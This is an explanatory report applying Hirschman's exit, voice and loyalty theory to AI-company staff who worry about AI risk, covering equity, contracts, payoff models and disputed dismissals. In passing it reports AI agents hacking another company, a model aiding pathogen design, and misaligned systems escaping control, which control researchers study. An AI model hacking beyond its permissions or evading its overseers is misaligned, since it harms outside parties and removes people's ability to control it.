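# Exit, voice and loyalty: how employees worried about AI risk dissent inside AI companies

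## What are exit, voice and loyalty, and how do they apply to an AI company?

Exit, voice and loyalty come from a theory that the economist Albert O. Hirschman published in 1970 in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States*. The theory describes what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that affects which they choose, and how soon. Social scientists have since applied these ideas to many other subjects, including emigration, party politics, city neighbourhoods and the workplace.

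Some employees face the same choice at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people who work there think the technology they are building could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting in ways its makers can no longer control. An employee who thinks the company is taking dangerous risks has to decide whether to argue, keep quiet or resign.

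### Hirschman and the Nigerian railway

Hirschman had himself left several countries. He was born in Berlin in 1915, left Germany in 1933 and fought in the Spanish Civil War, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Albert O. Hirschman 1915–2012* (2012), an obituary from the Princeton research centre where he spent the last part of his career. He later left Italy because of Mussolini's racial laws. In Marseille, after the French defeat of 1940, he obtained forged papers and scouted routes over the Pyrenees for a group that helped some 2,000 people get out of France. When the police began to track him, he crossed the mountains too. He reached the United States in 1941, advised the government of Colombia in the 1950s, and later taught at Yale, Columbia and Harvard.

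Hirschman's 1970 book grew out of a puzzle he met while studying development projects in the 1960s. Nigeria's state railway was losing freight to trucks, even cargo that should have suited rail best, such as peanuts bound for ports some 800 miles from the farms. The railway went on performing badly for years, though an economist would expect the loss of customers to push it to find and fix its problems.

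Hirschman gave two reasons why the railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. First, the railway belonged to the state, and its managers could count on public money to cover the losses, so losing customers did them little harm. Second, the customers with the most reason to complain could easily switch to trucks, and did. Had the railway been the only way to move goods across the country, its failings might have become a political scandal that forced the government to act. Because they could use trucks instead, Nigerians could put up with a bad railway more or less indefinitely.

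This was an awkward result for economists, who tended to regard leaving as the proper way to register discontent. Hirschman's favourite target was Milton Friedman, who wanted to give parents school vouchers so that they could express their views by moving their children to another school. Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them". He thought political scientists made the opposite mistake, studying protest and lobbying closely but overlooking the people who left.

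The railway case led to a more general idea, that organisations get into trouble when people react in a way they aren't used to responding to. A firm in a competitive market is set up to notice exit, because it watches its sales and investigates when they fall. Other organisations, especially monopolies, have to develop ways of hearing complaints because their members have nowhere else to go. A public body that might have responded to angry citizens may barely react when they leave, and its officials may even welcome the drop in complaints.

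### What the terms mean

Exit is leaving an organisation one is dissatisfied with. A person can usually do it alone and without explaining why. This makes exit attractive, but it also means that managers who see members leave know only that something may be wrong and have to guess what.

Voice is any attempt to change an organisation by objecting. Hirschman's definition ranges from faint grumbling to violent protest, so it includes both a private remark to one's boss and a demonstration outside the building. Voice takes time and effort, and nobody can be sure in advance that it will work, but it explains the objection. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a later essay with the same main title as his book, Hirschman (1980) contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with the lack of information in silent exit. He thought the difference mattered most where the people running a service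 did not yet know how to do it well. His example was day care for small children, where complaints help to educate the provider as well as protect the customer. Making advanced AI safe seems to fit the same category, since nobody has a settled method for it.

Exit can fail even to warn a company that something is wrong. Hirschman noted that if dissatisfied customers circulate among several equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains customers about as fast as it loses them, and none notices a problem. The same could happen in AI. If a developer loses a worried researcher to one rival and hires another worried researcher from a different rival, it still has the same number of researchers and no obvious reason to look for a problem.

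Loyalty is the hardest of the three to define. Hirschman used the word for an attachment that makes members stay longer than they would without it. Loyal members often stay because they hope the organisation will improve or that they can help improve it, and this gives them a reason to speak up. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman used loyalty as an "equation-filler", bringing it in whenever exit and voice did not explain the outcome. His complaint is partly fair. Some later writers made the term less clear by using it for staying and saying nothing, which confuses a feeling with an action. People also stay silent out of fear, indifference or the need to pay a mortgage. In this report, "loyalty" means only the attachment, not silence.

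Drawing on the work of the political scientist Stein Rokkan, Hirschman described a minimum of exit and of voice that any organisation needs, and a maximum of each that it can survive. Managers get no feedback and performance decays if there is too little of either. With too much, the organisation falls apart or cannot get anything done. He was thinking mostly of states, but the point also applies to companies.

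### From railway customers to AI employees

The theory needs two changes to fit an AI developer. The first is to the meaning of "decline". The railway's customers could agree that its service was poor, but an AI developer may be growing fast and releasing better products while some of its staff become unhappier. In chapter 7 of his book, Hirschman allows decline to mean a member's growing disagreement with the organisation's policies. Members can therefore differ over whether their organisation is in decline. If a company shortens its safety testing, one researcher may see a betrayal and another a sensible saving of time. The theory can describe what each does next without settling which of them is right about the danger.

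The members are also different. Hirschman wrote mainly about customers, and about members of bodies such as clubs, who resemble customers. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, a history of the idea, credits the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff with first applying his theory to employees, in 1984, but notes that people had been writing about employee voice for a century before either Hirschman's book or theirs. *Hirschman and Voice* (Allen, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2014) argues that a firm's relationship with its employees is fundamentally different from its relationship with its customers, above all because of power. It is fairly safe to assume that a firm wants to please its customers, but not that it wants to hear criticism from its employees.

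Complaining is riskier for an employee than for a customer. The Nigerian railway could not dismiss a shipper who complained, but a manager decides an employee's pay and promotion, and can move a troublesome person to a duller project or out of the company. Leaving is also less certain to help an employee. The customer in Hirschman's book weighs the certainty of a better product elsewhere against the doubtful prospect of improving the present one. For an employee, the present job is often the certain option, while leaving may mean months without a salary or a new employer with the same faults.

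Even loyalty may work differently for employees than for customers. A loyal customer complains because he wants the firm to do better, but an equally loyal employee may hold back, knowing that managers can mistake an objection for disloyalty.

The original theory also assumed that people would lose little by leaving, unless loyalty held them back. Hirschman later decided he had taken this too much for granted. His example was a manufacturer that had spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part. Switching would mean training another supplier from scratch, so the manufacturer had good reason to stay and sort out its quarrels even if it felt no loyalty. An employee who has spent years learning one company's systems is in a similar position. Leaving an AI developer usually has a more direct cost too, because of the way the company pays its staff.

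### Equity and contracts

AI developers typically pay staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or units that work much like shares. Its value rises with the company's, and at a fast-growing developer it can be worth far more than the salary. Equity vests, meaning that employees earn it in instalments by staying.

Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. (The figures are invented.) After eighteen months, $750,000 has vested, and the researcher would forfeit the other $1.25 million by resigning. This makes leaving expensive whatever the reason, even if nobody makes a threat.

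Vested equity can be hard to turn into cash. Holders can sell shares in a listed company, such as Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, on any weekday. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company normally restricts who may buy them. Staff therefore wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy equity from holders at a stated price for a limited period. The company usually has a say in who may take part, so someone who has resigned but still holds shares may depend on a former employer for the chance to sell them, which is another reason to stay on good terms.

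Contracts are the other constraint, and two kinds are easy to confuse. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's non-public information. Nearly every technology company asks new employees to sign one, usually to protect trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with information that is true or already public.

A confidentiality agreement alone would stop a researcher from describing an unpublished test in which a model gave dangerous advice, but the researcher could still tell a newspaper that the company is careless about safety. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid even that opinion, as well as a harsh remark about a report on the company's own website. The law limits what both kinds of contract can forbid, but a person deciding whether to speak may not know where those limits lie, or may not want to find out in court. The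 two contracts can also reinforce each other, since a critic who is not allowed to share the evidence is easier to dismiss. Companies can also tie these contracts to equity, as OpenAI did in the exit agreements that drew much criticism in 2024.

### Four things a worried employee can do

Hirschman often wrote as though a member had to choose between exit and voice. Barry objected that whether to leave and whether to speak are separate decisions. An employee of an AI developer therefore has four options.

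Arguing inside means staying and using voice. For example, a researcher who thinks a new model needs another month of testing writes a memo asking the head of the safety team for a delay. Staying silent means neither leaving nor objecting. A colleague who shares the researcher's fears might read the memo but say nothing, worried about the next promotion round. In a quiet exit, an employee resigns without publicly stating any objection. For example, an engineer who has lost confidence in the company tells everyone that it is time for a change and takes a university post. In a loud exit, the employee resigns and publicly objects to the employer's conduct. A team leader might publish a letter on the last day at work saying that the company ignored warnings about its model.

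The categories are not sharply separated. An employee who signs a public letter and keeps the job is still using voice without exit, even though the argument is no longer internal. One who resigns with a furious memo to colleagues but says nothing in public counts as a quiet exit. People also move from one course to another, often starting with a private objection and resigning a year or two later.

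The distinction between quiet and loud departures is older than the AI industry. Hirschman mentioned a project by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, who were collecting resignations from high office in the United States and Britain since 1900 to learn whether those who left had explained their dissent or gone silently, and whether this affected their chances of returning to public office. A minister's resignation is public, but when an engineer leaves an AI company without comment, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it was a protest or an ordinary change of job. Any count of the people who have left over safety is therefore likely to miss some of them.

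## What decides whether a worried employee argues, stays silent or leaves?

Hirschman thought that whether an organization's members speak up depends mainly on how willing they are to pass up the surer gain from leaving for an uncertain improvement, and on how much influence they think they have. Influence makes improvement more likely, so a head of research who sees the chief executive every week has more reason to object to a rushed release than an engineer who joined last month.

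Loyalty affects both judgements. Loyal members are more willing to gamble that the organisation will improve, and they often look for ways to gain influence. Hirschman thought influence also produces loyalty, because people grow fond of an organisation in which they have power or think they do. Friendly meetings with managers could therefore mislead a safety researcher into thinking she has influence, even if the managers have never changed a decision because of her.

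### How loyalty delays exit

In chapter 7 of his 1970 book, Hirschman drew a diagram that plots how much voice a loyal member uses against the extent of their disagreement with the organisation. A researcher at an AI developer could move along this curve as their disagreement with the company grows.

At first the researcher disagrees with small things, such as a shortened round of safety tests, and asks questions in meetings. Voice begins here and rises gradually as she finds more to object to. Her disagreement then reaches the point that Hirschman labelled XAL, for exit in the absence of loyalty, where a colleague with the same opinions but no attachment to the company would resign. She stays, but unhappily, like the German Communists who Hirschman said suffered "bellyaches" when they found the party line hard to accept. Since she isn't ready to leave, she puts more effort into changing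 the company, and the line showing voice on Hirschman's diagram becomes steeper.

If the disagreement keeps widening, she reaches TX, the threat of exit, and tells the head of research that she will resign unless the company restores the tests. Hirschman drew the line as vertical here because a threat suddenly adds a great deal to voice. Finally she reaches XWL, exit with loyalty, where even a loyal member gives up and leaves.

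The strength of someone's loyalty can be measured by the distance between the point where she would leave if she felt no loyalty (XAL) and the point where she leaves despite it (XWL). Hirschman also suggested measuring from XAL to the point where she threatens to leave (TX). The two measures can differ, since one person may not mention resigning until the week she does it, while another threatens early and then stays for years.

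Neither distance is easy to observe at an AI developer. A researcher who stays six months beyond XAL may be attached to the company or waiting for another $250,000 of equity to vest. Her behaviour during those months is a better clue than the date she leaves. The diagram implies that a loyal member argues harder after XAL, while someone who is only waiting for the money has good reason to stay quiet.

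The employee's threat to leave at TX works only if managers believe it, and they won't if they know that no other company would hire her or that leaving would ruin her. But if leaving were very easy, she would probably have left at XAL, before arguing in earnest. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when members can leave but don't find leaving too easy or too attractive. He considered this a paradox because loyalty discourages people from leaving but gets much of its force from their ability to leave.

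### Decline that loyal members don't notice

Hirschman also allowed for an earlier stage in which loyal members do not notice that their organisation is getting worse. He called this unconscious loyalist behaviour. These members do not complain, because they do not feel unhappy.

Hirschman expected this stage to last longer where joining had been hard, since people who have gone through a lot to get into something don't like to think they made a mistake. He drew on a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which students who had to read embarrassing material aloud before joining a discussion group later rated a dull discussion more highly than students who had joined easily. People who found it hard to join should therefore be slower to complain. But once the decline became too obvious to deny, Hirschman thought they would complain more vigorously than others,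 because fixing the organisation would show that they had been right to join.

Joining an AI developer can take effort and personal sacrifice. A researcher may have spent six years on a doctorate, moved to San Francisco and told doubtful friends that safety work is best done from the inside. If Hirschman was right, she may be slower to see that something has gone wrong than a colleague who took the job on a whim, and then fight harder. This is conjecture. Aronson and Mills measured what students thought of a discussion and did not test whether disappointed members eventually rebel.

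Having a lot to lose by leaving keeps members in, as loyalty does, but makes their threats to resign less believable. Hirschman expected organisations that punish exit severely to suppress voice as well.

### An invented example

Suppose an employee wants the company to let outside experts test every new model before release, and she values the reduction in risk at 100. The figures in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. She thinks she has a 4% chance of securing the change by arguing inside the company and a 5% chance by resigning and going public. She values the change at 100 either way, because she will still live with the danger after she leaves.

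Arguing inside lowers her payoff by 2 because of the effort and friction. Staying lowers it by 4, whether or not she speaks, because she is uncomfortable working on something she thinks is unsafe. Leaving lowers it by 3 because of lost pay and equity, and leaving loudly lowers it by 1 more because of the publicity. Arguing inside is therefore worth 0.04 × 100 − 2 − 4, or −2. Leaving loudly is worth 0.05 × 100 − 3 − 1, or 1, which makes it her best option. The table also shows how the results change with different figures.

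| Option | Starting figures | Inside chance rises to 0.10 | Risk reduction worth 0 | Leaving costs 9, arguing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue inside | −2 | **4** | −6 | −5 |
| Stay silent | −4 | −4 | −4 | **−4** |
| Leave quietly | −3 | −3 | **−3** | −9 |
| Leave loudly | **1** | 1 | −4 | −5 |

A worried employee with a 0.10 chance of success inside the company should stay and argue. If she did not care about reducing the risk, she would leave quietly, since staying is unpleasant and she would gain nothing by speaking. Silence is her best option in the last column, where she has a lot of equity at stake and managers punish objections, although she cares as much about the danger as she did at the start.

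The result depends heavily on guesses. With the other starting figures unchanged, arguing inside beats a loud exit once the chance of changing the company's mind from inside is above 0.07. Nobody can tell a 0.04 chance from a 0.08 one, so two employees with the same values and fears could reasonably make opposite choices. Hirschman's point about influence matters here because a researcher who overestimates how much managers listen to her may stay for years when she would do more good outside.

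She can also argue for a few months and leave loudly if she fails. If the discomfort of those months is only 1, her expected payoff is 4 from the chance of winning inside, plus 0.96 × 1 from the loud exit after a failure, minus 2 for arguing and 1 for discomfort. That comes to 1.96, which is better than leaving loudly on the first day. It often makes sense to argue first, because resigning is harder to reverse.

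### Neglect, silence and leaving it to others

In 1982 the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and colleagues, who were studying unhappy couples, added "neglect" to Hirschman's three responses. Neglect means staying but putting in less effort and letting things get worse. Dan Farrell applied the idea to dissatisfied employees in 1983, and in 1989 Michael Withey and William Cooper tried to predict which employees would choose each response. Researchers in this tradition usually use "loyalty" to mean waiting quietly in the hope that things will improve.

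Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, count neglect as a form of exit rather than a separate category, because people who neglect their work accept the change they dislike and alter their behaviour to suit themselves. They also see no reason to assume that people who stay and do nothing are hopeful, since such people may be resigned to their situation.

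Neglect and exit may affect an AI developer very differently. When a safety tester resigns, managers can see the vacancy. A tester who has become discouraged may stay and keep signing off test results without reading them closely, leaving the company with less protection than it thinks it has. This could add to the danger that discouraged the tester in the first place.

An employee may also keep quiet because she hopes somebody else will speak. If the company agrees to outside testing, everyone who wanted it benefits, even those who did nothing. In the example above, suppose a colleague's memo has already given the change a 0.04 chance, and a second memo would raise this to 0.05. By writing it, she would have an expected gain of 1 but would lose 2, so she leaves it to her colleague. If everyone expects a colleague to go first, nobody writes anything. Economists call this free-riding, and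 Barry raised it as an objection to Hirschman in 1974.

Hirschman later replied to this kind of argument that people sometimes enjoy taking part in a cause, so the effort is part of the reward. This is plausible for a march or an open letter with hundreds of signatures, but it seems less likely for an awkward meeting with one's manager.

### When does a company have to listen?

The worked example treats the chance of success as fixed. In practice, it depends on what managers expect the employee to do after a refusal. Two later works examined this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side must consider how the other will react. Both describe citizens and governments, but they apply to any organisation that people can leave.

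*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) treats voice as collective bargaining. Applied to a company, the model has leaders choose a policy between 0, which suits them best, and 1, which suits the employees best. If the employees leave, they get a payoff *a* and the leaders get *b*. These add up to less than 1, so the two sides can always do better by staying together, with a combined gain of 1 − *a* − *b*.

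If the employees are not organised, the leaders offer them a policy worth *a*, just enough to stop them leaving. If the employees organise, they can also bargain for half of the saving, which brings their payoff to (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, but organising reduces that payoff by *w*. Organising is therefore worthwhile only when *w* is less than (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.3 and organising costs 0.2. Unorganised employees get 0.2, while organised ones get 0.45, or 0.25 after their costs, so they organise. Then a rival starts hiring, and *a* rises to 0.4. Organised employees could now get 0.55 because their threat to leave is stronger, but that is only 0.35 after their costs. Unorganised employees get 0.4, so they stop bargaining and take the offer.

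This makes Hirschman's paradox more precise. Better outside jobs strengthen employees who have already organised, but give other employees less reason to organise. The employees in this example are better off for having stopped complaining, since they get 0.4 instead of 0.25. A manager who saw only that the complaints had ended might not realise that the company was now giving employees more of what they wanted.

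Employees also have less reason to organise when the company could easily do without them. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with long wage delays. The delays were concentrated at employers that dominated the local job market and had little to fear from workers leaving. Similarly, an AI developer has little to fear from losing a junior tester it could replace in a month, but more to fear from losing one of the few people who know how to run its largest training jobs.

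Gehlbach's model also helps clarify the old dispute over loyalty by separating two meanings of the word. Loyalty can make leaving painful, which lets leaders offer members less, knowing they will put up with it. It can also be a feeling of responsibility for improving the organisation, which makes speaking up less of a burden. A company can more easily take for granted a researcher who can't bear to leave her friends than one who feels a duty to object. Members may gain from the second kind of loyalty, but the first leaves them worse off even when it pushes them into organising.

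Leaders in the model always gain by making it harder for members to voice dissent. It is less clear that they gain by making exit harder, because members who can't easily leave accept worse terms but are also more likely to organise. Unvested equity should have the same two effects, letting a company concede less to its staff but giving them a stronger reason to argue together.

Nobody leaves in Gehlbach's model, because all the members are alike and the leaders know exactly what it takes to keep them. AI companies do lose people. Their staff differ in how much they worry and in how easily they can find other work, and a company may be happy to see its most persistent critic go. Gehlbach says a fuller model would need to include such differences.

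#### One employee and one company

Clark and colleagues' simpler game makes it easier to follow a single employee. The company has taken away a benefit she values, such as time for safety tests, which is worth 1 to whichever side has it. She can leave for a payoff of *E*, stay silent for a payoff of 0, or object, which lowers her payoff by *c*. If she objects, the company can give the benefit back or ignore her, and if it ignores her, she can still leave or stay. Keeping her is worth *L* to the company.

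The game can be solved by working backwards from the employee's final decision. An employee whom the company has ignored will leave only if *E* is above 0, meaning that leaving is better than putting up with things. Otherwise the company can safely ignore her, however much it needs her. If *E* is above 0, the company has to choose between keeping the benefit, worth 1, and keeping the employee, worth *L*. It gives up the benefit only when *L* is more than 1. Voice therefore succeeds only if the employee can credibly threaten to leave and the company depends on her.

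Suppose *E* is 0.3, *c* is 0.2 and *L* is 1.5. The employee objects, the company gives way, and she ends up with 0.8. If *L* is only 0.7, she knows the company would let her go, so she leaves at once without arguing. If *E* is −0.1, she stays and says nothing. If another company's offer raises *E* to 0.9, she leaves even though her employer would have given way, because winning the argument would be worth only 0.8. Clark and colleagues compare such people to wealthy parents who could force a state school to improve but send their children to a private one instead.

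Silence is therefore hard to interpret. Employees may be content, or they may have no better option than staying and know that objecting is useless. In a longer version of the game, the company first decides whether to take the benefit away, and it doesn't do so to employees it needs who could leave. The employees with the most power therefore never have to complain, so counting objections inside an AI developer would be a poor way to find out who influences it.

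In the basic game, an employee who knows the company will ignore her doesn't bother to object, so the game can't produce the familiar sequence in which she objects, is ignored and resigns. Clark and colleagues produce that sequence by assuming she doesn't know how much the company depends on her. She objects because she believes it needs her, learns that it doesn't, and leaves. This seems a fair description of what might happen to a respected safety researcher at a company whose priorities have shifted towards products.

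Employees who have little influence individually can gain it by acting together. A company that could spare any one engineer might not survive losing most of its staff, which is why the mass threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023 was so powerful.

Clark and colleagues conclude that voice works because people might leave. They think Hirschman had the logic backwards when he wrote that people decide whether to leave by considering how well voice might work. Their conclusion assumes that the organisation got worse because of a deliberate choice that benefits the people in charge, whereas Hirschman imagined a decline that managers would want to correct if they knew about it.

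Disputes over AI risk can be of either kind. If executives have knowingly cut testing to beat a rival, despite the danger, an employee probably needs some sort of threat. If they believe the model is safe, a researcher who shows them a test in which it helped to design a pathogen may change their minds without threatening to resign, since they want to avoid a pandemic too. The game leaves out this sort of persuasion. It also leaves out an employee who stays and makes the dispute public, which could hurt the company more than losing her would. The claim that voice is useless without exit is therefore too strong for AI companies, though it is probably right when each side already knows what the other thinks.

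### What speaking up costs inside a company

Much of the survey evidence on the risks of speaking up comes from software engineers in general. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. Regret about a project is very different from fear of a catastrophe, but the results suggest that silence is common even among people with misgivings.

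Employees who do speak up often say they suffered for it. Computer Weekly reported a survey by the computer scientist Junade Ali in which 75% of the 116 software engineers who said they had reported wrongdoing to their employers also said they had faced retaliation. This ranged from dismissal, bullying and lost promotions to "being treated differently", which is hard to distinguish from ordinary tension after a disagreement. The figure also depends on the engineers' view of their managers' motives. Still, colleagues deciding whether to speak up would hear much the same stories. Ali also described a "bystander effect", in which engineers accept that something is wrong but don't report it.

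In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers to name their own ethical concerns, rather than respond to a list of principles, and to say what they felt able to do about those concerns. The second question is close to Hirschman's question about influence, and the paper's title suggests that recognising a problem is often easier than acting on it.

There is less evidence about employees of AI companies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign appeal, draws on interviews with current and former employees of leading developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The appeal was written to change company policies, and a few interviews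 can't show how common these fears are.

Researchers running a larger survey have to check that respondents work in the industry without making them reveal their identities. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, designed such a survey about the barriers to speaking up and included trivial questions that only insiders could answer.

#### Disputed dismissals

Dismissal is normally the most severe penalty an employer can impose for speaking up. It is hard to study because the company and the employee tend to disagree about the reason for it.

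OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had angered managers by sharing it with board members. He said the supposed leak was a safety document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

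The next case concerned sexual content rather than catastrophic risk. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president at OpenAI whose job included safety, had opposed its plan to allow such content in ChatGPT. The company fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her contributions and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, Frank Landymore reported for Futurism.

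Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing some with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A week later the researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders. They said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had acted after a thorough investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (AP, 2026) quotes the company calling their conduct a "breach of trust".

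None of this shows that OpenAI dismisses people for arguing inside the company. The stated offence of Aschenbrenner and the three researchers was passing information to outsiders, which many employers would punish whatever the motive. But safety researchers often have to work with outsiders. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact when two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone in that job may find it hard to know exactly what they are allowed to share. A company could also get rid of a critic by enforcing a real rule more strictly against her than against others, so even proof that she broke the rule would not establish why she was dismissed.

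Colleagues can't read the personnel file, so a justified dismissal can look to them much like a pretext. The three researchers argued that their treatment would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. In the invented example, raising the penalty for arguing inside from 2 to 5 makes arguing a worse choice than silence, but leaving loudly remains the best choice for an employee who can afford it.

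## Is it better to stay when the danger reaches everyone anyway?

The employee in the payoff example valued safer AI just as much after resigning, because she would still face the danger. In chapter 7 of his 1970 book, Hirschman started from the economist's idea of a public good and argued that this changes what it means to leave.

### Why nobody can fully leave

A public good, such as national defence, is something everyone in a community gets whether or not they helped to provide it. A public evil is a harm that reaches everyone in the community, including people who have left the organisation producing it.

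Customers can escape the faults of most products by no longer using them. A driver who gives up on an unreliable make of car no longer suffers its breakdowns and needn't care if its later cars are worse. An engineer who resigns from an AI developer stops helping to make its models, but she can't fully exit because she is still exposed to the harm they could do. If one of them later helps somebody start a pandemic, she is in as much danger as the colleagues who stayed.

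She also has to consider how her leaving would affect the organisation. Hirschman's example was a parent deciding whether to move a child from a state school to a private one. If the parents who care most about teaching leave, the state school may get worse, and they will still live in a town where most people were educated there. A parent who foresees this may decide to stay, for selfish reasons as well as public-spirited ones.

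A customer has more reason to leave as a product gets worse, but the same reasoning can strengthen an employee's case for staying as an organisation deteriorates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety researcher's work cuts the chance of a catastrophe from her company's models by a tenth. If the chance without her is 1%, her leaving adds 0.1 percentage points. If the company becomes reckless and the chance without her rises to 10%, her leaving adds a full percentage point, which gives her ten times as much reason to stay.

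This assumes she keeps her influence, but a company that takes bigger risks probably also listens less to people who object. If her work now removes only a hundredth of the danger, staying is worth 0.1 of a point, the same as before the company became reckless. If she has even less influence than that, staying is worth less than it was before, even though the danger has grown.

Hirschman thought that an employee who can't escape the harm by leaving is really choosing between voice from within and voice from without. She can keep trying to change the company from inside, or resign and fight its policies from outside. She has to judge when she would be more effective outside. Leaving quietly does badly by this standard, because she gives up her influence inside without using the freedom to speak that she gains. It makes more sense if she then does useful safety work elsewhere.

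Hirschman's main examples came from government, where a minister who wants to attack official policy normally has to resign first. At an AI developer, people can sometimes criticize policy publicly and keep their jobs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). People who had resigned earlier gave similar warnings, but the public support from key staff who were staying was new (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

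Hirschman extended the argument to organisations that can inflict "public evils of truly ultimate proportions", by which he meant powerful states. He reasoned that the more dangerous a government's course, the more the world needs some of its more sensible officials to be there, with their influence intact, when a crisis breaks out. They may have to put up with a lot in the meantime, and he granted that this called for a measure of "spinelessness". But their silence is useful only if it turns into voice at the decisive moment. An official who says nothing for ten years does the world a great service if he then talks a president out of a nuclear strike, but if he stays silent then too, he has only helped to run the government.

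### The warning from Vietnam

Hirschman did not entirely trust this argument. In chapter 8 he discussed American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but would not resign over it because they thought they could do more good by staying. He believed they greatly overestimated their influence. An official who only wanted to keep his post could also use the argument to tell himself he was making a sacrifice for his country.

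Hirschman drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), a first-hand account by James Thomson, who was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966. Doubters did speak up, Thomson wrote, but the government neutralised them through what he called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to speak his piece. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had given the opposing case a full hearing, and the escalation continued.

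Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson, got similar treatment. Johnson is said to have greeted him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he enjoyed the role himself. His boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", which gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

Hirschman thought that official dissenters lost power because they became predictable. If everyone at a meeting knows beforehand that Ball will oppose the bombing, they can discount what he says. They also have little reason to fear that he will resign, since arguing the other side has become his job.

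Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official gives way on one issue so that colleagues will still listen to him on the next, then gives way again for the same reason when the next one comes. Even rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure, kept quiet because they did not want to lose their connection with power.

The administration also used its doubters for public relations, because they were good at soothing other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues had worked on Indochina since 1954, but spent three quarters of his time on tasks such as drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

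A well-known safety researcher could help an AI company in a similar way just by working there. Managers can mention her to reassure a nervous recruit or a sceptical legislator, even if they have never taken her advice.

Thomson was describing events he had taken part in, and nobody can know what would have happened if the doubters had behaved differently. He conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. Many safety staff are also in a different position from Ball, who could only argue. An engineer at an AI developer may be able to build something, such as a system that monitors the company's models for dangerous behaviour, that can do some good even if she never persuades the executives.

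### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a careless AI developer where only ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The company sometimes talks about AI risks, but it is in a hurry and won't spend much on reducing them. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the damage an AI system could do if it turned against its makers. He finds the scenario "scarily plausible" and thinks ten such people would be much better than none.

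The ten would have little political capital, so their best hope is to be less trouble to keep than to fire. Their safety measures could use perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and must barely affect anyone else's work, because colleagues would soon get rid of anything that slowed them down. Within those limits, the ten could make it harder for an AI system to escape the company's control, collect concrete evidence of danger to persuade other people, and do research towards a model they could trust with more of the work. People outside the company could help by developing techniques simple enough for the ten to use.

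Shlegeris said in the discussion below the essay that he usually advises worried people to stay at a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He does not apply this to Anthropic, where one more person makes less difference because many would already try to put reasonable measures in place. His advice fits Hirschman's argument, since it gives people more reason to stay at a worse company.

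Insiders may also know about an alarming test result long before anyone outside does. One reader suggested that the ten could leak such evidence or blow the whistle. Another reader thought a careless company might prevent them from publishing it, or stop the research altogether.

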